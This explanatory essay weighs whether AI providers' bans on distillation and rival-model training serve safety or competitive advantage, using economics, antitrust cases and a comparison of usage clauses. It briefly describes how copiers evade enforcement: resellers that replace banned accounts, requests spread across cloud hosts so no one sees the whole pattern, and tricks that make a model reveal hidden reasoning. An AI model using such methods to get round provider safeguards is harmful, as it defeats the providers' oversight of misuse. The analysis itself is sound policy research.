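# Whether AI Usage-Term Enforcement Serves Safety or Competitive Advantage

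## Usage terms, distillation and the two claims in dispute

Companies that build large AI models mostly sell access to them and keep the models on servers that they or their partners run. Anthropic sells access to its Claude models this way, OpenAI to its GPT models and Google to Gemini. Such a company is a provider, and its usage terms are the contract and policies governing what customers may do with a model and its outputs. Some usage terms forbid things that hardly anyone defends, such as designing a biological weapon. Others bar customers from building a rival model, or exclude customers because of where they or their owners come from. Providers often cite safety or national security when they enforce these rules, including when they cut off a competitor. Critics reply that the providers are protecting their market position.

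The argument intensified in February 2026, when two American providers accused Chinese companies of training models on the outputs of American models. Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), and the Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI had sent Congress a memo about DeepSeek. By late April, the White House had issued a memorandum on the practice and a House committee had approved a bill against it.

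### How providers sell access and enforce their terms

Most individuals use a model through an app. Businesses more often use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model and receive answers. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft also host other firms' models and sell access to them, as do authorised resellers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers people on all of these routes, including end users of someone else's product built on Claude. Individuals also agree to Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), and API customers to its *Commercial Terms of Service*.

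How a customer reaches a model determines who can monitor its use. On its own API, a provider sees nearly everything, including the prompts, payment details, network address and pattern of use over time. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share customers' inputs or outputs with the model's maker. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out that the maker may then see little or nothing, and that a customer who spreads requests over several hosts shows each host only a fragment of them.

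Enforcement starts with classifiers, separate AI systems that flag requests or answers of a given kind. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* describes filters that may block an answer once a classifier has flagged the exchange. Anthropic can make the filters more sensitive for a user who keeps breaking the rules, then relax them after a period without violations. It concedes that they sometimes flag harmless content and miss violations. An API account may carry the traffic of thousands of people, so Anthropic bases warnings on the level of violations across the whole account, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. The company can also slow, limit, suspend or ban an account, and a banned user can appeal. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. A breach of any Anthropic policy can lead to a ban, so we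 can infer little from the total about how the company treats rivals.

Providers can also make their models' answers less useful to a copier. Many hide the reasoning trace, the step-by-step working a model writes before its answer, because it makes good training material. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was developing ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for training without making them worse for ordinary customers.

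Under its contract, Anthropic may suspend a business customer as soon as it reasonably believes the customer is breaking the rules, and may end the agreement for any reason or none on thirty days' notice. A provider with terms like these doesn't need a safety reason to drop a rival, so if it gives one, it is probably addressing the public, other customers or the government.

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) found that model makers had suspended accounts over their usage terms, but found none that had sought damages or a court order. They suspect that the makers know their legal case is weak. Copyright probably does not cover a model's outputs, and a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If a customer posts Claude's answers online, a stranger who trains on them has not broken any agreement. That leaves control over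 access as the main tool, but excluded customers can get around it. Anthropic reports that resellers serving these customers replace each banned account with a new one. CNAS found a reseller that lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses.

### Three kinds of clause

A safety clause bars a harmful use, whoever the customer is. For example, Anthropic's ban on using Claude to design biological weapons applies equally to a student, a drug company and a competing AI lab.

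A non-compete clause bars using a model or its outputs to build a competing model or product. OpenAI's agreement with business customers forbids them from using outputs to develop competing AI models, with some exceptions. This restriction applies whether or not the new model would be dangerous.

A regional restriction bars customers by country or by who owns them. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) denies access to a company in Singapore if a parent headquartered in China owns more than half of it, even if the company only wants help with its payroll software.

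Providers do not always separate competitive concerns from safety and security ones. Anthropic bans training models on Claude's outputs in the same usage policy that bans weapons work. When it tightened its regional restriction, it warned in a single paragraph about foreign military and intelligence services and about Chinese firms that might use Claude to "compete globally with trusted technology companies" in the United States and allied countries.

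### Distillation, step by step

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Suppose a company wants its small model to get better at fixing faulty code. It writes a large set of programming problems, or has a model write them. It sends each problem to the stronger model, the "teacher", and stores the answers, perhaps discarding those that fail when run. It then trains its own model, the "student", on each problem and its answer, adjusting the student's parameters slightly each time to make the teacher's answer more likely. After enough examples, the student also does better on similar problems outside the set.

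Google researchers developed the method in 2015 for image and speech recognition. In its early form, the student learned to match the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible answer. A teacher might give a photograph 90% for "dog", 9% for "wolf" and 1% for "cat", and the student could learn from these percentages that dogs look more like wolves than like cats. Customers of modern language models normally get only text, but a student can still learn a lot from it. The word "distillation" now also covers other uses of a teacher, such as cleaning a training set or grading the student's attempts so that it learns which strategies succeed.

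Distillation does not copy the teacher's parameters. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, stressed that it cannot "steal" a model wholesale, but lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of building its own. Toner, who leads a security research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, also explained that companies routinely distil their own models because big models are slow and expensive to run. Google distils its larger Gemini models into the Gemini Flash series, which gives customers much of the ability at a lower price.

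Distillation between companies uses the same training procedure, but the teacher's owner has not agreed to it and may lose customers to the student. The copier pays for API calls rather than for the research, data and computing power that the owner funded. Unauthorised distillation, meaning distillation that the provider of the stronger model has forbidden, seems to be common. Asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, Elon Musk answered "Partly", and said that AI companies generally distil one another. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, writes in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that providers had largely left their non-compete clauses unenforced before the dispute with the Chinese labs. He also shows that the category is blurred. A team might use a GPT model to make training data for a small tool that turns PDFs into clean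 text, run the tool over a large number of documents, and train a new model on the result. It is unclear whether that team has distilled GPT. Lambert would reserve harsh words for the use of false identities and of tricks that make a model reveal its hidden reasoning, which he would call abuse of the API.

CNAS defines "adversarial distillation" as large-scale, unauthorised extraction for the benefit of a foreign adversary. An American start-up that did the same thing to Claude would breach Anthropic's terms but fall outside that definition. The same technique can therefore breach a contract without threatening national security.

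### The safety claim

The argument that unauthorised distillation is dangerous starts from the claim that a student model can acquire the teacher's skill without its safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. Many of these safeguards run on the provider's servers, outside the model, so distillation does not copy them. The teacher's outputs do include refusals, but a copier who wants capability has little reason to collect them. Anthropic concludes that models built this way are unlikely to keep the safeguards, and that the result is proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to more developers or users. If the copier then releases an open-weight model, publishing the parameters so that anyone can run or alter it, nobody can recall it.

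The new users may include armies and security services. CNAS warns that Chinese models with the hacking capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would make intrusions into American infrastructure faster and harder to detect.

Helping rivals also speeds up a race. A developer can delay a release for more testing much more easily with a year's lead than with a month's, and distillation shortens the lead at low cost. Wildeford argues in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that the gain also compounds, because developers increasingly use AI to do AI research, so a lab that copies today's capabilities starts from a better position when it builds the next model. According to an essay in Just Security, labs that extract capabilities without paying for the compute, engineering and safety work behind them also erode the economic base of the companies that did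 pay. If all this is right, a rule against training rival models is itself a safety measure, even when the provider profits from it.

The argument depends on many assumptions. Sokhansanj (2026), in the legal commentary *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, accepts that the danger deserves study but holds that too little is known about how much distillation contributes to models near the frontier. The argument also applies to some targets better than others. The non-compete clause clearly covers a careful competitor that trains on Claude's answers and then adds good filters of its own, but only the worry about racing applies in that case, not the worry about missing safeguards.

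### The competition claim

Critics point out that a company would want a non-compete clause even if its model were harmless. Henderson and Lemley accept that providers have good reason to write terms against misuse, but say the bar on competitors serves "less noble ends", because companies that trained their models on content scraped from others want to stop anyone from doing the same to them. CNAS, which favours strong action against distillation, also says that a provider's strategy depends on having more capable models than its competitors, so the harm from enabling one of them outweighs what the API traffic earns.

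The rules also affect ordinary customers. Anthropic's business customers own the outputs they pay for, but they need its permission to train an AI model on them. For example, an insurer that has bought two years of Claude's assessments of its claims would save money by training a small in-house model on them. Without permission, it has to keep paying for Claude or start again with data from elsewhere. The rules therefore keep customers dependent on Anthropic as well as weakening rivals by denying them good training data.

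Usage terms that restrict distillation may leave users worse off. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) presents an economic model of an incumbent with a state-of-the-art AI model and an entrant that trains a smaller one by distilling from it. In this economic model, distillation can benefit users by raising the quality of the products on the market. The incumbent can respond by distilling its own AI model, which under some conditions drives the entrant out entirely. Because the analysis concerns market outcomes, it cannot show why any real provider acted, but it does show that an incumbent has a market position to defend.

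Critics say AI companies talk about safety because Congress is less receptive to a company that wants its revenue protected than to one that reports a national security threat, which may even lead to sanctions on its competitors. OpenAI's memo made both kinds of argument, and its accusation that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American labs is a commercial complaint. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies with closed models stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open-weight ones. It also reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, said this could amount to regulatory capture, in which rules written for safety end up entrenching the largest firms. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) argues that American labs have recast a widely accepted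 technique as theft and a security threat. Sacks and a Chinese university both have interests in the dispute, but Sokhansanj reasons more carefully and reaches a similar worry that capability and economic power will gather in a few hands if the leading labs may learn from everyone else and also stop others from learning from their models.

Critics allege pretext, meaning that safety is the stated reason for enforcement but not the real one. This is harder to prove than it looks, because nearly every provider gains when a rival loses access, so the gain alone does not show whether the provider's safety concern was sincere.

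### Motive, effect and justification

People in this dispute often confuse three questions: why the provider acted, whether its action made anyone safer, and whether the action was right.

Suppose a start-up is training a model on a provider's answers about virology and plans to publish the parameters with no filters. The provider's managers care only about sales and close the account because the start-up is a competitor. If the start-up has no other teacher model of that quality, the dangerous model arrives late or never, and a decision made for sales has reduced the danger. In a second case, the managers close the account because they sincerely fear an engineered pandemic, but the start-up buys access through a reseller the same afternoon or switches to an open-weight model that is nearly as good. The closure has not reduced the danger, and the classifier that caught the start-up has also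 locked out a university group working on vaccines.

Whether either act was justified depends on the harm it did and on whether a narrower measure would have worked. Toner told the Senate that measures against distillation are likely to flag legitimate activity as well. Some objections would remain even if the motive were pure and the result good. Henderson and Lemley want legislatures, not private contracts, to separate good uses of AI from bad ones. But many people think a company may refuse to supply a competitor without any public-spirited reason. They can accept the cutoff and object only to a false account of it.

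Motive still matters to the question of effect because the provider holds most of the evidence. It alone sees the full traffic on its API, so outsiders have to decide how far to trust its description of the threat. Sokhansanj suggests that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, should measure whether distillation improves dangerous capabilities and whether it removes safeguards. With those results, lawmakers could assess the danger without first deciding whether to trust the company that reported it.

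## What each motive predicts

A provider usually gains when a rival loses access, whatever the provider's reasons for enforcing its terms. The best evidence of motive therefore comes from cases where a provider worried about danger would act differently from one worried about rivals. Identifying those cases takes some theory, most of which predates modern AI.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

When the economist Bruce Yandle began reviewing proposed regulations for the US government in 1976, he was surprised to find that some companies facing expensive rules feared he would succeed in removing them. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) explains this with the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, also support them because they profit when legal sellers have to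 close. The Baptists provide the public reason for the law. Yandle thought the pattern was very old, citing a clause that London's weavers got into Magna Carta requiring all cloth in the kingdom to match the London standard.

Several people have applied the idea to AI. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave it a section of his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023). Fudzilla (2023) quotes him as saying that large technology companies encourage fear because they would earn more from a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, another investor's reply, shares his enthusiasm for the technology but objects that he dismisses the risks and pigeonholes everyone who raises them. Yandle made the comparison himself in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, after OpenAI's Sam Altman had asked the Senate for an agency to license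 powerful AI systems. He allowed that Altman's appeal "may well be altruistic", but noted that a sheltered market could also give OpenAI an advantage as it helped to write the standards for everyone else.

David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, more bluntly accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Axios, *New AI battle*, 2025). According to The Decoder, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks was still making the accusation in August 2026, after leaving the post.

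Yandle's theory explains why moral and commercial interests so often support the same rule. It is little help in working out which interest motivates a particular person. It also applies to the accusers, since Andreessen invests in AI companies. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, adds that alliances of this kind "need not be cynical".

Usage terms also differ from the laws Yandle described. His bootleggers and Baptists were separate groups that both had to persuade a legislature, but a provider writes its own rules. Its safety team and its sales team may want to cut off the same customer, and the manager who decides may agree with both.

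### What a provider gains by refusing a rival

The bootleggers gain because the law hampers their competitors. Salop and Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) explains when a company can profit in a similar way. A company that cuts its prices to drive out rivals loses money at first and may never win it back. Raising the rivals' costs is safer because the company can profit even if they stay in business. As soon as their costs rise, they sell less, and the company can raise its price or take a larger share of the market. This may also cost the company very little. Their example is a compulsory product standard that shuts out rivals but that the dominant firm can meet almost for free.

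In their model, a dominant firm competes with a fringe of small firms. It chooses its output x, its price p and the intensity a of some cost-raising strategy, and tries to maximise its profit:

px − C(x, a), where x = D(p) − S(p, a)

C is the dominant firm's total cost, D is total market demand at price p, and S is the fringe's supply. Raising a reduces the fringe's supply, which leaves more buyers for the dominant firm. The strategy is profitable if, at the firm's original output, the price it can charge rises by more than its average cost does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI company sells a coding assistant for $14 a month, and that cutting off its rivals' access to good training data lets it charge $16. If enforcing the ban and losing its rivals as customers add 50 cents to its average cost, it earns an extra $1.50 a month on each subscription.

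This works only if the rivals cannot easily replace what they lose. In *Exclusion and Antitrust*, Krattenmaker and Salop describe the allegation that Alcoa contracted with electric utilities in 1914 to withhold power from rival aluminium producers. Since Alcoa was not buying the electricity for itself, the contracts would have been worth having only if its rivals struggled to find power elsewhere. A lab that loses access to Claude can probably turn to GPT or an open-weight model, so a refusal by one provider may do it little harm unless the others also refuse. Economists also disagree about how often companies manage to profit this way. Coate and Kleit tested the theory against two well-known cases, found that the facts did not fit, and judged its practical uses "extremely limited".

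Liebeler, a critic of Krattenmaker and Salop, thought they had neglected efficiency, since conduct that hurts rivals may also have a productive purpose. For AI providers, the obvious such purpose is preventing free-riding. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lab is considering spending $1 billion on a model that would earn $1.4 billion before it went out of date. If a copier can reproduce most of the model's abilities for $50 million and undercut the lab within months, the lab may expect to earn only $800 million. It will then not build the model, leaving nothing to copy. A ban on copying can therefore raise rivals' costs and still leave users better off in the long run, which is much the same reasoning that supports patents.

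It is hard to know how much protection is enough. Once a model exists, copying it brings users cheaper products, and a head start of a few months may already let the lab recover its investment. The free-rider argument is also commercial, since it applies equally to a model that only writes speeches and one that can hack a power station. A provider can argue that its revenue pays for safety research, but then the safety benefit depends on how it spends the money.

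### When an act reveals a motive

Suppose a provider enforces a rule whenever the safety and competitive benefits it expects add up to more than the drawbacks, which include lost revenue, staff time and the annoyance of other customers. If the safety benefit is 10, the competitive benefit is 10 and the drawbacks total 5, the provider will enforce the rule. It would have done the same for either benefit alone, so we can't infer its motive from the decision.

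If each benefit is 4 and the cost is still 5, the provider acts only because the two benefits add up to 8. If either motive were absent, the customer would keep its account, so neither motive alone is the "real" reason.

A provider's motive is easier to infer when one benefit is close to zero. A provider that acts when the safety benefit is 0 and the competitive benefit is 10 must have a commercial reason, or some reason outside the model. If a provider knows that a customer poses a serious danger but no competitive threat, and leaves the account open, it probably cares less about safety than it says.

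Sorting customers by whether they are dangerous and whether they are rivals gives four combinations:

| Customer | If safety drives enforcement | If competition drives enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous rival | Loses access | Loses access |
| Dangerous non-rival | Loses access, even if it pays well | Keeps access, unless a scandal would cost more than the account earns |
| Harmless rival | Keeps access | Loses access |
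| Harmless non-rival | Keeps access | Keeps access |

Most of the evidence about a provider's motive comes from how it treats dangerous non-rivals and harmless rivals. A security contractor that spends heavily on API calls and uses them to write intrusion software is a dangerous non-rival. A start-up that trains a small customer-service chatbot on a provider's outputs and competes with the provider's own chatbot is a harmless rival.

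People will argue about who belongs in which row. Anyone who thinks that a race between labs is itself dangerous will say that a lab near the frontier cannot be a harmless rival, however good its filters. That argument is much weaker for the chatbot start-up, which is nowhere near the frontier. Under the scandal exception, a provider that cares only about money will still ban a would-be poisoner if the story might reach the newspapers. The best evidence of a safety motive is therefore a provider banning a dangerous customer whom the public would never have heard about.

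Neither motive explains well why a provider would cut off a harmless customer that isn't a rival. The provider may have made a mistake, or it may be following the law or a broad rule of its own. Anthropic's rule against Chinese-owned customers can produce such cases.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule updates the odds between two explanations by multiplying them by how many times more likely the new evidence is under the first explanation than under the second. In an example with invented numbers, suppose an observer begins with even odds, 1 to 1, between "competition drives this provider's enforcement" and "safety drives it".

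The provider closes the account of a rival that is training a model to design pathogens. The observer thinks this had a 90% chance of happening under either explanation, so the odds stay at 1 to 1 and would still be 1 to 1 after fifty more cases of the same kind.

Then the provider cuts off the chatbot start-up. The observer puts the chance of this at 60% if competition drives enforcement and 15% if safety does. The cutoff is four times as likely if competition is the motive, so the odds move to 4 to 1 in favor of competition, a probability of 80%.

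Nearly all of the disagreement is about the inputs to this calculation. Suppose a safety advocate persuades the observer that a cautious provider might well cut off any company training on its outputs, because it cannot tell in advance which ones will be dangerous. The 15% then rises to 40%, the ratio falls from 4 to 1.5, and the probability drops from 80% to 60%. Both sides can therefore agree on every fact about the start-up and still differ by 20 percentage points.

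Two mistakes would make the result look firmer than it is. The first is to count one decision several times. If a single policy change shuts out ten start-ups on one day, the observer has seen roughly one decision, but multiplying the odds by four for each start-up would give odds of about a million to one. The second is to ignore how cases become public. A rival with a press office complains when it loses access, whereas a fraudster or an aspiring bomb-maker keeps quiet, so the cases that reach the news will include too many rivals even if the provider treats everyone alike.

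### How courts look for a disguised motive

Judges have often had to decide whether a company's or government's stated reason for acting was its real one. Competition cases also depend on market power and harm to competition as a whole, but the reasoning about motive is useful even without those elements.

In *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court considered Kodak's refusal to sell copier parts to independent repair firms. Kodak said it wanted to protect repair quality, because customers would blame its machines for other people's bad work. But it sold parts to customers who repaired their own copiers, and they were just as likely to blame Kodak. Kodak also said the policy kept its inventory costs down. The number of parts needed, however, depends on how often the machines break, not on who repairs them. There was also evidence that Kodak had pressed equipment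 owners and parts brokers not to supply the repair firms, which could not have lowered its inventory costs.

Kodak's remaining defence was that the repair firms were free-riding on its investment in product development. The Court replied that these firms had paid to train workers and stock parts. Kodak was calling them free riders because they had not also entered the equipment and parts markets, and the Court found no support for that view in its earlier cases.

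The Court found enough doubt about Kodak's reasons to require a trial, though it did not find that Kodak had lied and said that Kodak's arguments might still prove correct. The same method works well for AI. We can check whether a provider exempts people who pose the same danger, and whether it takes steps that its stated reason cannot explain. For example, if a provider says that nobody may train on its outputs because the resulting models lack safeguards, we can check whether it sells a training licence to a partner without requiring any safeguards.

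Lawyers disagree about how far to take this. Justice Scalia, dissenting with two colleagues, argued that the Court was policing a power that nearly every maker of durable goods has over its own spare parts. Twenty years later, Gleklen (2012) found "Not Much to Show for It" in *The ISO Litigation Legacy of Eastman Kodak Co. v. Image Technical Services*. Equipment makers had by then begun to defend their refusals as a lawful use of intellectual property, and one appeals court had largely accepted this defense in a case about Xerox. Klein and Wiley write in *Competitive Price Discrimination as an Antitrust Justification* that the decision "essentially immunized" owners of intellectual property who refuse to deal. Under such a rule, a company's motive hardly matters because it may refuse for any reason.

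In the 2001 Microsoft case, the appeals court set out a four-step test, summarised in LexPlug's *United States v. Microsoft Corporation*. The plaintiff must first show that the conduct harms competition. The company may then offer a justification, which the plaintiff can try to rebut. If the justification survives, the plaintiff must show that the harm outweighs the benefit. The court examined Microsoft's restrictions one at a time. It accepted a technical reason for letting Windows override a user's choice of browser in a few situations, but found no adequate reason for several other restrictions that favoured Microsoft's own browser. A provider's rules also need to be judged one at a time, because a sound reason for one does not justify the others.

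In cases about agreements between companies, American courts also ask whether a less restrictive alternative would have achieved the same benefit. A provider that fears a rival will extract knowledge about pathogens could block biology requests and keep serving the rival's programmers. To justify closing the whole account, it would need another reason, perhaps that the rival evaded an earlier, narrower block.

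Trade law deals with governments, whose restrictions can also serve both safety and commercial advantage. Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) lets a country restrict trade to protect health, among other aims, as long as the measure is not "a disguised restriction on international trade". In 1990 Thailand defended a ban on importing cigarettes as a health measure, although its state monopoly was selling cigarettes at home. The panel rejected the defence because Thailand could have used advertising bans and labelling rules that covered every brand. Brazil had a better case in 2007 for banning imported retreaded tyres, because disease-carrying mosquitoes breed in the water that collects in old tyres. The judges accepted the health purpose, but they ruled that Brazil had applied the ban unfairly by exempting some of its South American neighbours for reasons unrelated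 to health.

### Five tests of a provider's motive

The cigarette case depended on how well a rule fit the danger it supposedly addressed. For AI, we can ask whether a provider's rule covers the dangerous conduct and leaves most harmless conduct alone. This is the easiest test to apply, because the terms are public. But poor fit also has an innocent explanation. Yandle noticed that government agencies find simple rules that apply to everyone easier to enforce, and that such rules leave fewer decisions to get wrong. A provider with millions of accounts has the same reason to write broad rules, whatever its motive.

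Equal treatment means that two customers who do the same thing get the same response, whether or not one of them is a rival. This would be the strongest test if outsiders could find well-matched pairs, but they rarely can. The provider may know that one of two similar-looking companies used false names or ignored three warnings, but be unable to publish this. Favouritism can also have causes other than rivalry, such as reluctance to lose the biggest accounts.

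Enforcement that loses the provider revenue or favour without weakening a rival is evidence of a safety motive, because a company that cared only about money would avoid it. But a reputation for caution is worth money, especially with banks, hospitals and regulators, so a loss this year may be an investment. The company is also often the only source for how much it lost. And a provider that has never made such a sacrifice may never have had a dangerous customer worth keeping.

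A provider acting on a real danger has reason to publish its rule, tell the customers it affects and let outsiders check the evidence. A restriction that is hidden, or whose stated purpose keeps changing, is more consistent with safety being a pretext. But even an honest provider will withhold some details, because an exact account of how it detects copying would help the copiers. It might show those details to a government tester or an auditor instead. Openness can also reveal a commercial motive, since a company may say frankly that it is protecting its business.

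Another test is whether the provider accepts the limit it imposes on others. If a capability is too dangerous for a rival to build, the provider should be able to say why it is safe to build it itself. The provider is inconsistent only if it does the same thing it forbids. Anthropic calls distillation legitimate when labs distil their own models, which does not contradict a ban on copying other companies' models. Training on a rival's outputs against the rival's terms would contradict it.

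A company can pass this test and still be acting for profit. Salop and Scheffman point out that a measure that raises every firm's costs, including the dominant firm's, can increase profits across an industry that is hard to enter. Companies that agree to slow down together may be preventing a disaster or running a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, suspect a cartel and call the leading AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

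A company can also fail this test in good faith, because its managers may believe that they are more careful than their rivals and that the world is safer if they stay ahead. In experiments in the 1990s, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave people the same file from a real lawsuit, assigned them to one side and paid them for predicting the judge's award accurately. People on the plaintiff's side predicted higher awards than people on the defendant's side. The gap shrank when people read the file before learning which side they were on.

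Managers at an AI company know whose interests they represent before they read anything about the danger. If those interests have shaped their beliefs, their emails will contain no secret plan, because they believe what they tell the public. The bias might still show over time, for example if the company judges a capability too dangerous to release while a rival's version is better, then judges it safe enough once its own version is ahead.

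## What the written terms prohibit

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers to build models that compete with them. A provider worried mainly about danger might instead forbid customers to train powerful models without safeguards, whether or not those models were for sale.

### The clauses compared

| Developer and customer | What the customer may not build | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals | Models that compete with OpenAI | None |
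| OpenAI, businesses | AI models that compete with OpenAI's products | In-house classifiers, and models customised through OpenAI's own services |
| Anthropic, individuals | Competing products, including any AI model | None |
| Anthropic, businesses | Competing products, including competing AI models | Whatever Anthropic expressly approves |
| Google, Gemini API | Models that compete with the service | None |
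| DeepSeek | No ban on training rival models | Not needed |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | No ban on training rival models, but the largest companies need a separate licence | Not needed |

None of these rules depends on how dangerous the customer's model is or what safeguards it has.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) for individuals has a single line that prohibits using outputs to "develop models that compete with OpenAI". "Develop" covers more than "train", so an engineer at a rival lab who pastes code written by GPT into a training program could break the rule without distilling anything.

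OpenAI's "Permitted Exception" lets business customers use outputs to train models that mainly classify or organise data, as long as they don't distribute or sell those models. A hospital could have GPT label referral letters by urgency, then train a small in-house sorter on the labels. If it sold the sorter to other hospitals, it would lose the exception, and OpenAI could ask whether the sorter competed with its own products. The exception also lets customers use outputs to customise OpenAI's models through its paid services, but this permission doesn't cover training an open-weight model on the same data.

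Anthropic's clause is broader because it covers products as well as models. *Use Restrictions and Competing Products*, from the terms-tracking service ConductAtlas, points out that the contract never defines a "competing product or service". The clause can therefore cover more products as Anthropic's business grows. If a start-up builds a contract-checking tool on Claude and Anthropic later launches its own, the start-up may be in breach without having changed anything.

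Anthropic's terms for individuals list among competing uses "to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". Read literally, this would prohibit a student from using Claude to build a model that distinguishes oak leaves from maple leaves. Anthropic surely doesn't care about such a project, but the wording gives it the right to object.

xAI also restricts competitors, in broader language than OpenAI or Google. Davidson, Muir and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms of these four companies and DeepSeek as they stood in November 2025 and found substantial variation.

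Unlike the American companies, DeepSeek let customers use its API outputs for distillation, a policy it announced when it released its R1 model in January 2025. It also published R1's parameters under the MIT licence, which imposes almost no conditions. A company trying to catch up has less to lose from being copied, so we can infer little from these terms about how DeepSeek would behave if it were ahead.

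Meta's early licences for its open-weight Llama models barred developers from using Llama's outputs to improve any other large language model. Meta dropped that ban with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and instead asked developers who released a model trained on Llama's outputs to begin its name with "Llama". It kept a rule that a company with more than 700 million monthly users must ask for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. That rule depends on how many people use a company's products rather than on what its models can do.

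### When the clauses appeared

OpenAI's ban on using outputs to develop competing models predates the dispute with Chinese labs. The company's March 2023 terms, held in the software licence archive ScanCode LicenseDB (2023), already included the ban in almost the same words as the current terms for individuals. By August 2023, OpenAI (2023) had given business customers both current exceptions. It repeated them in its November terms and had moved them into a separate definition by May 2025. The current business agreement took effect in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026).

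Anthropic's May 2024 business terms had the same ban on competing products as today's terms but did not ban resale. A version dated June 2025 added a resale ban, and ConductAtlas found that version still in force in October 2026. The resale ban helps Anthropic keep out customers it has excluded, many of whom buy through resellers. It also stops anyone from reselling Anthropic's product for less than Anthropic charges.

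Anthropic has a second rule in its usage policy. An older version forbade customers to use prompts and results to train an AI model, in a list that also covered spam, phishing and malware. It did not mention competition. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the latest changes as clarifications of existing rules. According to ConductAtlas, the new version still requires permission to train other models on Claude's outputs.

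So OpenAI cannot have written its clause in response to DeepSeek's success or to the national security arguments of 2026. But companies often find new reasons for existing rules, so the clause may still be useful against those threats now.

### How well the rules fit the danger

In one hypothetical case, a two-person company uses GPT's answers to train a small model that writes restaurant menus, and sells it for less than a ChatGPT subscription. The model is harmless, but it arguably competes with OpenAI, so the clause covers it. In another, a criminal group has GPT label thousands of malware samples by how likely antivirus software is to miss them, then trains a classifier on the labels. The classifier is dangerous, but it falls within the Permitted Exception because it sorts data and the group keeps it in-house.

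OpenAI could still cut off the criminals, because its contract separately requires customers to obey the law and its usage policies. A provider with good safety clauses doesn't need a non-compete clause to deal with people who intend harm.

Safety clauses work less well against a careless developer who intends no harm. Such a developer might train a general model on GPT's answers and publish the parameters, which others could then misuse. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives such releases as a main reason for opposing unauthorised distillation. A non-compete clause covers the careless developer if the model competes, but it applies equally to developers with excellent filters or tiny models.

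OpenAI's exceptions are consistent with both safety and competitive motives. Someone worried about proliferation would also worry less about a classifier that a company keeps in-house. When a customer customises a model on OpenAI's servers, OpenAI can keep charging for the model, but it can also monitor it and switch it off.

Providers can defend broad clauses on practical grounds. A provider sees a customer's requests but not its training run, and neither of them knows what the new model can do until it exists. A ban on only "dangerous" models would lead to an argument in almost every case. The customer could also show the provider good filters and remove them a week later. It is easier to ban all competing models and not enforce the ban against harmless ones.

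This defence has some merit, but "competing" isn't a precise term either, and OpenAI and Anthropic already use danger as a standard elsewhere in their terms. OpenAI may suspend a customer in a "Security Emergency", which includes any use that could reasonably lead to a "credible risk of harm", and it promises reasonable efforts to keep the suspension narrow. Anthropic lets security and life-science researchers apply for adjusted safeguards if their work is legitimate but risky. It could similarly vet companies that want to distil Claude. Its business terms already let it approve exceptions but give no criteria, so it could grant permission to the applicant with the best safety testing or to the one that pays most.

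The ease of applying a broad rule also doesn't explain why the terms draw the line at competition. A ban on training any model, like the one in Anthropic's older usage policy, is just as easy to apply and also covers dangerous models that compete with nobody. On this test, that policy fits the danger better than OpenAI's non-compete clause does, though it burdens harmless projects more. Both companies' non-compete clauses follow competition much more closely than danger.

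### Whether a court would enforce them

Henderson and Lemley's doubts about enforcement begin with ownership. American copyright law requires a human author, and a federal appeals court confirmed this in March 2025, a few months after their article, in a case about a picture that its owner credited entirely to an AI system. Henderson and Lemley see little basis for a provider to claim rights in its model's output, and they think even the model's parameters may be too functional for copyright to protect.

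OpenAI and Anthropic both assign customers their rights in outputs, "if any", which suggests that the providers' lawyers are also unsure whether they have any. Anthropic transfers its rights only if the customer obeys its terms, so a customer who distils Claude might never receive them, though Anthropic has kept nothing if no such rights exist.

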